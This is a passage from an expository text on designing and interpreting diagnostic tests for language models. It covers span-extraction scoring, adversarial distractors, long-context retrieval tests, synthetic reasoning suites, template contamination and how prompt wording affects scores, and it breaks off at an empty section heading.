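A span is an unbroken run of words in a text. In span extraction, a model reads a passage and a question and copies out the span that answers the question. The task is like choosing from a list of every span in the passage. A passage of 120 words contains 7,260 spans (120 × 121 / 2), so a random guess almost never succeeds and the scores need no correction for guessing. But an extracted answer can be partly right, and the tester has to decide how much credit to give it.

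The usual scores for span extraction come from SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying workers to write questions and highlight the smallest part of the paragraph that answered each one. Arora and colleagues used one of these scores, token F1, for both extraction tasks in the Ask Me Anything suite.

### Exact match and token F1

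Both scores compare the output with a reference span after some clean-up. A copy of the official SQuAD scoring program on Hugging Face cleans up both texts in this order:

1. It changes capitals to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation.
3. It deletes the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. It reduces every gap to a single space.

Exact match requires the cleaned texts to be identical. Token F1 gives credit for shared words, using the same formula as ROUGE-1:

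token F1 = 2m / (a + b)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of words in the output and the reference, and *m* is the number of words they share. If an item has several references, the program keeps the best score.

Arora and colleagues' published biography item lists facts about a photojournalist in labelled fields. Two of them are "name: robert king" and "birthname: robert whitfield king", and the question asks for the birthname. Some possible outputs score as follows:

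| Output | Token F1 | Exact match | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Whitfield King. | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
| The birthname is Robert Whitfield King. | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |
| robert king | 0.80 | 0 | No, wrong field |
| robert king (photojournalist) | 0.67 | 0 | No, wrong field |
| whitfield king robert | 1.00 | 0 | No, wrong order |

If a model wrongly copies the "name" field, its answer shares two words with the reference and gets a token F1 of 0.8, which is higher than the score for giving the right name in a full sentence. If all 50 items were like this one, a model that always copied the wrong field would average 0.8 with no correct answers. Exact match would score this model 0, but it would also score the correct full-sentence answer 0.

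Partial credit is often fair. Sen and Saffari, in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, prefer token F1 because where an answer starts and ends can be arbitrary. They would give a model some credit for "Charles III" when the reference is "King Charles III". That output scores 0.8, but it would score the same if the missing word were a middle name that the question was meant to test. A builder can avoid this problem by choosing biographies in which the competing fields share no words, or by marking any output that equals another field as wrong.

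The clean-up can also cause errors. It turns "2.5" into "25", so an output of 25 would count as an exact match. It turns the date range "1688-1692" into the single word "16881692", so "1688 to 1692" would score 0 on both measures.

### When the answer is the first sentence

Arora and colleagues consider the other extraction task harder. Its published example is a five-sentence news story about 3-D images of Simon Bolivar, and the model has to copy the sentence containing "Simon Bolivar". That sentence comes first, so a model that always copied the first sentence would pass. A simple text search would also pass, because no other sentence contains the full name.

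One item doesn't show where the answers are in the other 49 passages. Anyone with the full set could count how often the answer is in the first sentence and report the score of a program that always copies that sentence. The builder could also ask several questions about each passage. In the Bolivar story, "Hugo Chavez" appears only in the second sentence and "Peru" only in the third. A model that always copied the first sentence would get token F1 scores of 0 and 0.11 on these questions.

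Small errors lower token F1 less when the reference is a long sentence. The story's first sentence has 15 words after clean-up, three of them from the opening "Caracas, Venezuela (CNN)". An answer that omits those three words still scores 0.89. Copying the entire story scores 0.27, so a model could average 27% without ever selecting a span.

### Testing each demand alone

Extraction makes four demands on a model. It has to find the right place, decide where the answer starts and ends, copy the words exactly, and recognise when the passage has no answer. A suite can test each of these separately:

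| Demand | Input | Requested output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the place | Passage with numbered sentences | Number of the sentence with the answer | Right number or not |
| Fixing the boundaries | That sentence, with one word of the answer marked | The whole answer | Words missing or added at each end |
| Copying | Passage with the whole answer marked | The marked text | Character-by-character match, without clean-up |
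| Noticing a missing answer | Passage without the answer | A statement that the answer is missing | Right and wrong refusals, counted separately |

Results on SQuAD show why locating an answer and marking its exact boundaries need separate scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues' simple statistical model chose the right sentence for 79.3% of questions but matched the reference exactly for only 40.0%. They concluded that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span within the sentence. However, the model could choose only from phrases that a grammar program had identified, and 22.7% of the correct answers were not among these, so some of its boundary errors were unavoidable.

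People also disagree about where an answer begins and ends. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one worker's answers with those of others, exact match was 77.0% and token F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives a token F1 of 0.67. With one reference per item, a suite would also mark down careful human readers for such differences. The builder can store several references, or specify in the question how much to include.

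For the copying test, the marked text should contain details that a model might correct instead of copying, such as an unusual spelling or a missing comma. SQuAD's clean-up of answers before scoring would hide changes to capitals and punctuation, which matter in a quotation or a line of code.

The easiest way to test whether a model recognizes that an answer is missing is to delete the answer from the text. Without its "birthname" line, the biography gives no birthname, so a model that answers "robert king" is wrong. The suite should also contain the intact biography, since a model that refused every question would get all the unanswerable items right.

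### What the early SQuAD models learned

A model can find many answers without understanding much of the passage. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) described a rule that picks a span of the type the question asks for, close to words from the question. In one example, the question asks when building activity took place on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage gives dates for three buildings, and the rule picks the dates next to the church's name.

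They then built a small neural network, FastQA, around this idea. A basic version had a token F1 of 58.2%. Adding an input that marked which words of the passage also appeared in the question raised this to 71.8%. With further small changes, FastQA reached 77.1% on SQuAD's test set, close to the 77.9% of the best single model then on the leaderboard. When Weissenborn and colleagues checked some of its answers, the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 mistakes. One mistake was on a question about the date of Fresno's record low temperature, where the passage also gave the date of the record high.

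Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether other models depended on similar cues. At the end of each paragraph, they added a sentence that seemed to answer the question but didn't. A program altered the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. It then invented an answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

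One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. The test then adds a sentence giving Jeff Dean the jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". BiDAF, a leading model at the time, answered "John Elway" before the addition and "Jeff Dean" after it.

Across 16 models, average token F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4% when each question was scored on the most damaging of up to five added sentences. Using the most damaging sentence also makes the test harder for people, so a fairer comparison uses one sentence picked at random. The models' average then fell about 29 points, to 46.6%, while the human score fell from 92.6% to 89.2%. Jia and Liang examined the failures of four models and found that 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence, which matched the question's wording and type.

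Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score on the altered test from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. A diagnostic suite should therefore vary the position and content of its distractors, or a model may learn the pattern of the test.

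Scores on the ordinary SQuAD test kept rising. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best systems passed the human token F1 score of 91.2% in September 2018. SQuAD 2.0 added over 50,000 unanswerable questions written to resemble answerable ones. Systems passed the human score on this version in March 2019, ten months after the first results. By 2020 the top scores were 95.4% on the original test and 93.0% on SQuAD 2.0.

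Sen and Saffari then took a standard model of the period, BERT, trained it on SQuAD 2.0 and damaged the test items in various ways:

| Test items | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.6% |
| Sentences of the passage in random order | 70.5% |
| First half of the question only | 36.4% |
| First word of the question only | 22.8% |

The small effect of shuffling is not necessarily a fault, since a question about a single sentence should have the same answer wherever the sentence stands. The last row is stronger evidence of a fault, because nobody can tell from "Who" alone what the question is. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, scored 50.3% on that set when given only the first word of each question, compared with 73.5% when given whole questions. Even a program that returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on scored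 35.9%.

Sen and Saffari also found that when questions shared many words with the passage, models did better on the answerable ones and worse on the unanswerable ones. Test builders should therefore write unanswerable questions that share many words with the passage. Otherwise, a model can get them right just by treating low word overlap as a sign that a question is unanswerable.

More recent tests use small edits to find such habits. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports results on DROP, whose questions require counting, comparison or arithmetic as well as finding facts in a passage. OpenAI's o3-mini had a token F1 of 84.3%, compared with 96.4% for people, but it answered every item correctly in only 53.5% of the groups of slightly different items. DROP tests much more than extraction, so these errors may well come from the arithmetic.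 The same method would suit the biography task, where one version could swap the values of "name" and "birthname" and another could leave one out.

### Finding a sentence in a long text

Current models can read inputs far longer than a SQuAD paragraph, and locating the answer is a larger part of the task when the text is long. In the best-known test, called "needle in a haystack", the tester plants an unrelated sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. In a common version, the planted sentence is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and the surrounding text comes from essays by the investor Paul Graham. The tester varies the length of the text and the position of the sentence within it.

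The test is useful for checking whether a model can use long inputs at all. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports results for Lucie-7B, an open model, before and after it was trained to accept 32,000 tokens. Before that training, the model could not find the sentence in longer texts. Afterwards, it found the sentence at almost every depth in texts of up to nearly 34,000 tokens.

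A perfect score is weaker evidence of skill at extraction, for several reasons. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a sentence unrelated to its surroundings is easier to find. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) adds that the answer directly follows the words that the question repeats, so the model can find those words and continue from there. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) reports that models have more trouble finding shorter planted passages.

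*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes the task harder in stages. It plants sentences that assign a "special magic number" to a keyword. Some versions add sentences with other keywords and numbers, and in the hardest of these, all the surrounding text consists of such distractors. Other versions ask for several numbers at once. A separate task hides a SQuAD paragraph among other SQuAD paragraphs and asks the hidden paragraph's original question, which is closer to ordinary extraction.

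They tested 17 models from 2024 or earlier on 13 tasks, with 500 items for each task at each input length. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the basic test, but their average over all 13 tasks fell as inputs grew longer. All of them supposedly handled at least 32,000 tokens, but at that length only half scored above the pass mark, which was the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. Since some tasks involve tracing variables or counting words, the average does not measure extraction alone.

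RULER's scorer also checks only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the output. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can find the answer, but it provides little information about whether the model can identify where the span starts and ends.

### Removing the shared words

The planted sentence and the question usually share words, just as "birthname" appears in both the biography and its question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the clue that shared words provide. In one item, the planted sentence describes a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model can connect the two only by using the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

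At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half what they had on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Its short-input score shows that it knew nearly all the necessary facts, so the fall must come from the longer input. But the test requires a model both to find a line and to draw an inference from it, and a model might fail at either step when the input is long.

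Asking a model for the location of the evidence as well as the answer can help separate retrieval errors from inference errors. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the NoLiMa items to do this, with inputs of 10,000 to 1 million characters. The lines are numbered, and the model must cite the planted line as evidence for its answer. If it cites the right line but answers wrongly, that suggests a problem with the inference. A right answer with a wrong citation may be a lucky guess. Some versions add a second line that contradicts general knowledge, to test whether the model answers from the text or from memory.

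*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lower performance even when a model retrieves the relevant information perfectly. A suite for long documents should therefore include the same item in a short passage and a long one, and score the citation and the answer separately in both.

The biography question could also be reworded to avoid the shared word "birthname". In "What was he called at birth?", the word "birth" matches the fields for birth name, place of birth and date of birth, so a model that only matches words would have three fields to choose from.

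### Picking the answer out of the reply

Long-input tests, like other free-text tasks, are harder to score when a model surrounds its answer with other text. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) compares several rules for picking the answer out of a reply, using questions with inputs of 128,000 tokens. One rule takes the last line of the reply. Another takes the first phrase of the type the question calls for, such as a person or a date.

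On Natural Questions, one version of the model scored 0.2 with the last-line rule and 22.2 with the type rule. Another version scored between 52.5 and 54.5 with every rule. The choice of rule can therefore change the gap between models as well as their scores. The stronger version leads by almost 54 points with the last-line rule and by about 32 with the type rule.

The type rule also partly repeats the shortcut that Weissenborn and colleagues found. If a reply mentions several people and the scorer picks one because the question begins with "who", the scorer has done part of the selection. When testing boundaries, it is safer to ask for only the answer, in a fixed field, and to report separately how often the model fails to comply.

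### How exactly do models copy?

SQuAD answers are too short to test copying thoroughly, and the clean-up hides some errors. Some RULER items are a stricter test because the model has to return a random 32-character identifier. It cannot guess the next character from its knowledge of language, and one wrong character makes the answer wrong. If a model copied each character correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 72% of these strings right. At 99.9%, it would get 97% right.

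A model can fail such items by copying the string wrongly or by not finding it. Hsieh and colleagues observed that one model, Yi-34B, often gave incomplete answers on long inputs and often failed to locate the information precisely. Marking the string in a short prompt would test copying alone. The models tested in RULER are also more than two years old, so their results are weak evidence of how accurately the leading models of late 2026 copy text.

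Random strings can't show whether a model corrects text it should copy, because they have no familiar form to correct. In ordinary text, the patterns a model has learned may help it copy a common phrase but cause errors when the source contains something unlikely, such as a misspelled name. The builder could test this with pairs of items, one with the name "Whitfield" and the other with "Whitfeild". A model that returned "Whitfield" both times would be correcting the text instead of copying it.

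The length of the copied text also matters. If errors are independent, a model that copies 99.9% of words correctly will reproduce a three-word name without error 99.7% of the time, but a 200-word contract clause only 82% of the time. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect exact-match score on short answers and still often make mistakes in long quotations. A copying test should include texts as long as those the model will copy in use, and report errors per thousand words as well as the share of perfect copies.

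## Does a high score show that the model has the ability?

A model can score 98% on a diagnostic task without having the ability its builder meant to test, even if the scorer never makes a mistake. The model may have used a shortcut, as some did when they answered multiple-choice items without seeing the question. It may have trained on items from the same template and learned a rule that works only for them. Or the items may be so small that a much simpler procedure always gives the right answer.

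The easiest task in bAbI, the 2015 suite of simulated stories, has this last problem. In one story, Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway and Mary travels to the office. The question is where Mary is. A program could score 100% on the task by finding the last sentence that names the person in the question and copying its final word, because characters in this task only move from place to place. The same program would fail on "Daniel was in the kitchen. Then he went to the studio", because the second sentence doesn't contain Daniel's name.

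### New combinations of old skills

Weston and colleagues' program writes each bAbI story as a series of commands, such as `joe go playground` and `joe get football`. It follows a few rules, so nobody can pick up an object someone else is holding. Each task allows only certain commands. The easiest uses only "go", and the next adds "get" and "drop". The program then varies the wording, so "get" may become "picked up", "grabbed" or "took". The same program generates the training and test items for a task, so the test stories are new but contain the same kinds of events, sentences and questions as the training stories.

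Weston and colleagues meant each task to test one skill and expected later tests to combine skills, but the suite had no such tests. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022) built a new generator that could mix the skills. For example, one original task requires tracking an object, and another requires working out who "he" is. A mixed task might be "John picked up the football. Then he went to the kitchen. Where is the football?"

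They trained models on 9,000 examples of each original task, then tested them on new items from those tasks and on mixed stories. EntNet and STM were designed for bAbI. BiDAF was a general question-answering network, while RoBERTa and T5 had also been trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

| Model | 7 tasks, original | 7 tasks, mixed | 12 tasks, original | 12 tasks, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
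| EntNet | 96.8% | 22.2% | 96.2% | 32.0% |
| STM | 99.4% | 26.7% | 99.3% | 35.7% |
| BiDAF | 99.98% | 30.5% | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 99.98% | 57.7% | – | – |
| T5 | 99.8% | 49.6% | 99.5% | 67.4% |

The models' scores were close on the original tasks but far apart on the mixed stories. Scores were higher with 12 tasks, but the five extra tasks include yes/no and counting questions, which are easier to guess because they have few possible answers. The higher scores therefore don't mean that those stories were easier to follow.

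Some of the drop may come from longer stories and longer chains of facts, as well as from the new combinations. In the seven-task test, the mixed stories averaged 20 sentences, compared with 13.5 in training, and a question depended on an average of 2.5 sentences, compared with 1.7. When only two tasks were combined, T5 still scored 98.1%, but EntNet fell to 72.0%.

T5 could learn most of what the mixed stories required. When Tamari and colleagues tripled the training set to about 190,000 examples by adding more questions about the original seven-task stories, its accuracy on the mixed stories rose to 71.6%. Training on 17,000 examples from more varied stories raised it to 95.8%. T5 had been able to reach nearly 100% with the original training set without learning rules that applied more widely.

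Even after varied training on all 12 tasks, T5 could contradict itself. In one case it correctly answered a question about where a character was, but answered "maybe" when asked whether the character was there. A model that kept a consistent record of the story would have answered "yes".

The original scores also poorly predicted accuracy on human-written questions. Across 20 models, they had almost no positive correlation with accuracy on SQuAD, while accuracy on the seven-task mixed stories had a correlation of 0.92. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results show how a high score can mislead, but not what current models can do.

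### What did the model know before the test?

If a model trains on a task before taking the test, a high score may reflect what it learned from that training. Talmor and colleagues designed oLMpics to separate this from what the model had already learned from ordinary text. In one task, the model filled a blank with "younger" or "older" in a sentence comparing two people's ages. They used several controls:

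- They tested each model before any training on the task.
- They trained it on increasing numbers of examples, usually from 62 to 4,000, to see how quickly it improved. The training ages were 43 to 120 and the test ages 15 to 38.
- They deleted nearly everything except the two numbers and the blank, and replaced the answers with "blah" and "ya".
- They kept the sentence but replaced "age" and "than" with nonsense words.
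- They trained a baseline that had word vectors but had not learned to process whole sentences.

The last two columns of the table give the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, with more weight on the smaller training sets.

| Model | Before training | Best after training | Loss without the sentence | Loss with nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 98% | 100% | 51 | 31 |
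| BERT, whole-word version | 70% | 100% | 15 | 13 |
| BERT-Large | 50% | 57% | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline | 49% | 79% | 0 | 0 |

Two models reached 100%, but for different reasons. RoBERTa could do the task almost perfectly before training, and its accuracy fell to chance when the sentence was removed. The whole-word version of BERT learned part of the task during training and could learn much of it from the numbers alone. The final scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

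In another task, the models chose between words such as "never", "sometimes" and "always" to complete statements about animals and objects. The best model reached 57% after training, far above the 20% expected from guessing. But the baseline reached 56%, so the models' earlier learning contributed almost nothing.

RoBERTa scored 98% on comparing ages, but this ability was also narrower than the score suggested. When the sentence gave birth years instead of ages, its accuracy was 76%. Talmor and colleagues then put ordinary ages into the birth-year sentence, for example by saying that one person was born in the year 21 and the other in the year 35. Accuracy fell to 12%. Guessing would have given 50%, so RoBERTa was consistently choosing the wrong answer. It seems to have treated the numbers as ages and largely ignored the word "born".

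The choice of wording also favoured high scores. Talmor and colleagues tried several phrasings of each task and kept the one with the highest average accuracy across models before training. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can do a task at all, but it overestimates how well the model would do with a typical phrasing.

Most testers now prompt a model instead of training it on the task, but solved examples in the prompt raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A tester can keep the numbers in those examples, replace the words with nonsense and see whether the model still succeeds.

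### Probes from dictionaries

Richardson and Sabharwal (2020), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, tested whether models trained on school science questions understood the words and categories those questions rely on. They used a program to generate five-option questions from a dictionary and from WordNet, a database that links about 117,000 concepts. The model has to choose, for example, the best definition of "nestled" in a sentence about a baby, or what something is a type of.

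To check whether the options gave away the answers, the team first trained simple models on the options alone. In an early version of the dictionary test, one of these models scored 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. This was partly because many wrong options came from dictionary entries without example sentences, while the right ones always came from entries with them. After the team removed those wrong options, the same kind of model scored 32% to 35%.

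The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy before and after it trained on up to 3,000 questions of each type, and the accuracy of a RoBERTa-based model that trained on the options alone:

| Question type | Before | After | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 77.1% | 89.3% | 28.6% |
| Synonym | 64.2% | 81.3% | 40.1% |
| More general category | 71.0% | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| More specific category | 58.6% | 89.4% | 37.5% |
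| Dictionary sense | 55.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |

The score of 87.7% for general categories is weaker evidence of ability than the score of 89.3% for definitions. A model could get well over half of the category questions right from clues in the options, and the team could not remove those clues despite several attempts.

Richardson and Sabharwal used the extra training to teach RoBERTa the question format. They argued that if a model learns a new test quickly without getting worse at its original one, it probably had the knowledge already. On one set of category questions, 100 examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 59% to 77%. After training on up to 3,000 examples, its score on the original science test fell by only 0.7 to 2.2 points, while an older type of network lost 5 to 7 points. The argument is weaker for general categories, where RoBERTa may have learned clues in the answer options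 as well as the format.

On questions about definitions, RoBERTa got every question right for 75% of concepts, with about ten questions per concept. Its accuracy on these questions was 89%, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have done this for only about 31% of concepts (0.89¹⁰). Its errors were therefore concentrated in a minority of concepts. On questions about more specific categories, it answered 81% correctly but got every question right for only 37% of concepts.

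### Larger items, same rule

To test whether a model has learned a general procedure, a builder can make the items larger without changing the rule. Richardson and Sabharwal did this with chains of categories. A terrier is a dog and a dog is an animal, so linking "terrier" to "animal" takes two steps. Before the extra training, RoBERTa's accuracy on more specific categories with closely related wrong options fell from 47% at one step to 15% at four, which is below chance.

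Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, used a task that a builder can enlarge almost without limit. They gave a model a grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. An invented grammar with three rules shows how this works:

- S → A B
- A → "red"
- B → "fox"

Starting from S, the rules can produce only "red fox", so the right answer is "yes" for "red fox" and "no" for "fox red". The real test used meaningless symbols instead of words. It had 200 grammars with fewer than 500 rules that replace one symbol with two others, and its strings were up to 50 symbols long.

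In the spring of 2025, the team tested eight models. Their overall accuracies, with "yes" and "no" items weighted equally, were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% |

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all were at or near chance when the grammar had close to 500 symbol-splitting rules. For strings of typical length, a tenfold increase in the number of these rules lowered o3's score by about 24 percentage points.

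In their written reasoning, the GPT-4.1 models often tried to derive short strings from the grammar's rules, which is a valid method. On longer strings, they increasingly guessed from features such as length. The distilled DeepSeek model once correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked the symbol "t27", which wasn't in the grammar. A high score on short strings can therefore reflect a method that the model abandons on longer ones, and a model can answer correctly without using a valid method.

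Panda and colleagues' arithmetic procedures are another test of this kind. Even large models lost accuracy on long procedures. Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B each lost more than 55 points as the procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B lost very little, but only because they already did badly on short procedures.

Scores may have fallen on longer procedures for reasons other than the number of steps. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, so missing answers could account for more than half of the average drop of 43 points. Some results of repeated multiplication also exceeded 10¹⁹⁰, which makes the arithmetic harder. Panda and colleagues found that the size of the result did not fully explain the failures, but a test builder could rule out this cause by choosing procedures whose results stay below 1,000.

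Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, and the strongest model Petty and colleagues tested was o3. Newer models may well stay accurate on much larger items, so the size at which these models failed is not necessarily a general limit.

### Has the model seen the template?

Public templates easily end up in training data. Weston and colleagues published the bAbI tasks and the program that generates them online, and later papers have repeated the examples. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), for instance, prints one from each of the 20 tasks. A model trained on web text may therefore have seen individual items, their templates or many stories from the generator.

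Fresh items prevent a model from succeeding by recalling stored answers. Petty and colleagues proved that, with *n* intermediate symbols and *t* final symbols, there are at least

2^(n³ + nt − 2n)

different grammars. Even with 5 intermediate and 10 final symbols, this is 2¹⁶⁵, or about 5 × 10⁴⁹, so a model is extremely unlikely to have seen a randomly generated one before.

Fresh items can't be used to tell whether a model has learned a rule that works only for one template. The bAbI results are a clear example because the models' training on the tasks is known. T5 scored 99.8% on stories it had never seen, but 49.6% when the skills appeared in new combinations. A model that comes across a few examples on the web might get much less concentrated training than T5 did, so accidental exposure may have a smaller effect.

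To test the effect of deliberate exposure to their task, Petty and colleagues trained the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models on 80% of the data from 100 grammars, with the correct answers, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this five times for each model and found no significant improvement, so familiarity with the format was not enough to make these two models succeed. The result may not hold for stronger models or for training that includes worked solutions. RoBERTa, by contrast, gained 18 points from 100 category questions, so the effect of exposure has to be measured separately for each task and model.

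A model can legitimately pass a test by using a method it learned in training. Petty and colleagues accept that a model may succeed on their test by applying a known method to new grammars, and most diagnostic suites require no more than this. Exposure to similar tasks in training becomes a problem when what the model learned fails outside the template.

Held-out templates can reveal whether exposure to the published templates has raised a model's score. A builder could write 20 templates for one operation, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Suppose a model released before publication scores 80% on the public half and 78% on the private half, while a later model scores 97% and 85%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 12, which suggests that exposure added about 10 points to the later model's public score. The earlier model provides a baseline, since the public templates may be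 a little easier. The private half can be used only for a limited time, because testing a model through a company's online service sends the items to that company.

### Checks that strengthen the conclusion

Different checks rule out different explanations for a high score. For a task that asks where the football is after a short story, a builder could use these:

| Check | What to change | Result that would count against the ability |
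|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | Ask the question without the story | Accuracy well above chance |
| Minimal pair | Add or remove one event that changes the answer | The same answer to both versions |
| New template | Ask "Is the football in the kitchen?" | Right on "where" questions but wrong on these |
| Larger size | Use 5, 10, 20 and 40 events | Accuracy that falls towards chance |

Minimal pairs are most useful when the model gets credit only for answering both versions correctly. For example, in one version John picks up the football, goes to the kitchen and then goes to the garden, so the football is in the garden. In the other, he drops it in the kitchen before he leaves. A program that always names John's last location would get half of the individual items right but none of the pairs. With six possible places, random guessing would get both right one time in 36.

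Pairs would also make the grammar test stricter. Petty and colleagues used random strings for their "no" items, and a model might reject some of these because the symbols look unlike anything the grammar produces. Their generator can instead slightly change a string that the grammar produces, which leaves fewer superficial clues. They recommend this version for stronger models.

The builder can then limit the conclusion to the conditions that the model handled well. After varied training on 12 bAbI tasks, T5 answered 99.0% of mixed questions correctly when the answer depended on one sentence, 96.3% when it depended on two and 81.2% when it depended on three or more. These scores are evidence that T5 could usually combine two facts from a bAbI story, but not that it could reliably follow longer chains.

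## Does a low score show that the model lacks the ability?

A low score can have several causes besides a lack of ability. The model may misunderstand the request or answer in an unexpected form, or the scorer may fail to recognise a correct answer, as apparently happened often with Multi-LMentry's German patterns. Suppose a model can perform the operation on 90% of items, understands the request 80% of the time and uses the expected form 90% of the time, and the scorer recognises 95% of its correct answers. If these failures are independent, the model will score about 62%.

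Psychologists have the same problem when they test young children. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows their idea of a task demand, a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand because the test then also requires reading, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder.

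### Restricted prompts and open questions

Arora and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they tested GPT-J-6B on CommitmentBank (CB), RTE and WSC, the benchmark about pronouns. The restricted prompts required particular words, such as "True" or "False", as the answer. The team rewrote the items as sentences with a blank to fill and as ordinary questions:

| Prompt | CB | WSC | RTE | Average |
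|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, eight solved examples | 22.0% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 41.7% |
| Restricted, with calibration | 58.9% | – | 59.2% | – |
| Fill in the blank | 48.2% | 56.0% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Open question | 83.3% | 69.2% | 62.0% | 71.5% |

About two-thirds of the average gain came from CB, which has only 56 items. If every item counts equally, accuracy rises from about 48% to 66%.

Calibration estimates how strongly a prompt favours each label regardless of the input, and adjusts the label probabilities to compensate. It doesn't change the question, yet it produced 60% of the gain on CB and more than two-thirds of the smaller gain on RTE. The model's probabilities therefore already contained much of the information needed to answer correctly, but a bias towards certain labels hid it.

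On WSC, a preference for one answer may have hidden any ability the models had. With a restricted prompt and three solved examples, GPT-J-6B got 38 of 104 items right (36.5%). With no solved examples, its F1 was 53.5% for "yes" and 0% for "no". (F1 for a label combines how often the model was right when it gave that label with the share of that label's items it found.) If "yes" is the right answer to 38 items, a program that always answered "yes" would get the same figures. BLOOM-7.1B scored 63.5%, as a program that always answered "no" would. Neither score is useful evidence of whether the model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

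The rewording also changed the WSC task from deciding whether a pronoun refers to a named candidate (the restricted prompt) to saying what it refers to (the open prompt). Arora and colleagues then checked whether the answer matched the candidate and counted any other answer as "no". On the same assumption about the right answers, a model that always named something irrelevant would score 63.5%, not far below the 69.2% in the table. GPT-J-6B wasn't always naming something irrelevant, at least with a full Ask Me Anything chain, because its F1 was then 61.3% for "yes" and 78.2% for "no".

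CB and RTE allow a fairer comparison because their open versions still ask for a yes-or-no answer. For example, a claim that arachnids had to be totally organic became "Did arachnids have to be totally organic?" On CB, F1 for "false" rose from 0% to 92.3% with a full chain, though F1 for "neither" reached only 28.6%. The solved examples changed along with the wording, so better examples may explain part of the gain, as they may on SST2.

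### Was it the training text?

Arora and colleagues suggest that open questions work better because they are more common in training text. GPT-J-6B learned from a large collection called the Pile, and the team searched a random 2% of it for each kind of wording:

| Wording | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive instruction | "true or false?" | 222 |
| Yes/no question | "Did …?" | 378,379 |
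| Open question | "Who …?" | 639,573 |

These counts exaggerate the difference. The restrictive patterns are mostly set phrases, while the pattern for "Did" accepts any text between that word and a question mark. A yes/no question followed directly by "yes" or "no" is closer to what the prompts contain. The team's counts for these total 8,179, which is 37 times the restrictive count, compared with about 1,700 times for all yes/no questions. Even 8,179 may be too high, because the printed pattern for "no" would also match "not" and "now".

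The team also counted how often each label appears in the sample, since a model might prefer common words. "No" appears 36 times as often as "yes", but GPT-J-6B seems to have favoured "yes" on WSC. On RTE, its F1 was higher for "false" when the prompt had no solved examples, and higher for "true" when the prompt had two solved examples of each label. The training text was the same both times, so word frequency can't explain the reversal.

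The counts only show a correlation. Restricted prompts are rare, but they also require the model to take an extra step, judging a statement and then reporting the judgement with a prescribed word. T0's results give some indirect support to the familiarity explanation, since T0 had trained on instructions with fixed answers and did better with such prompts than with the Ask Me Anything chains. A direct test would train two copies of a small model on the same text, adding a few thousand true-or-false questions for one and as many open questions for the other. If familiarity matters, the gap between the two formats should be smaller for the copy trained on true-or-false questions.

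### Did T0 learn to be brief?

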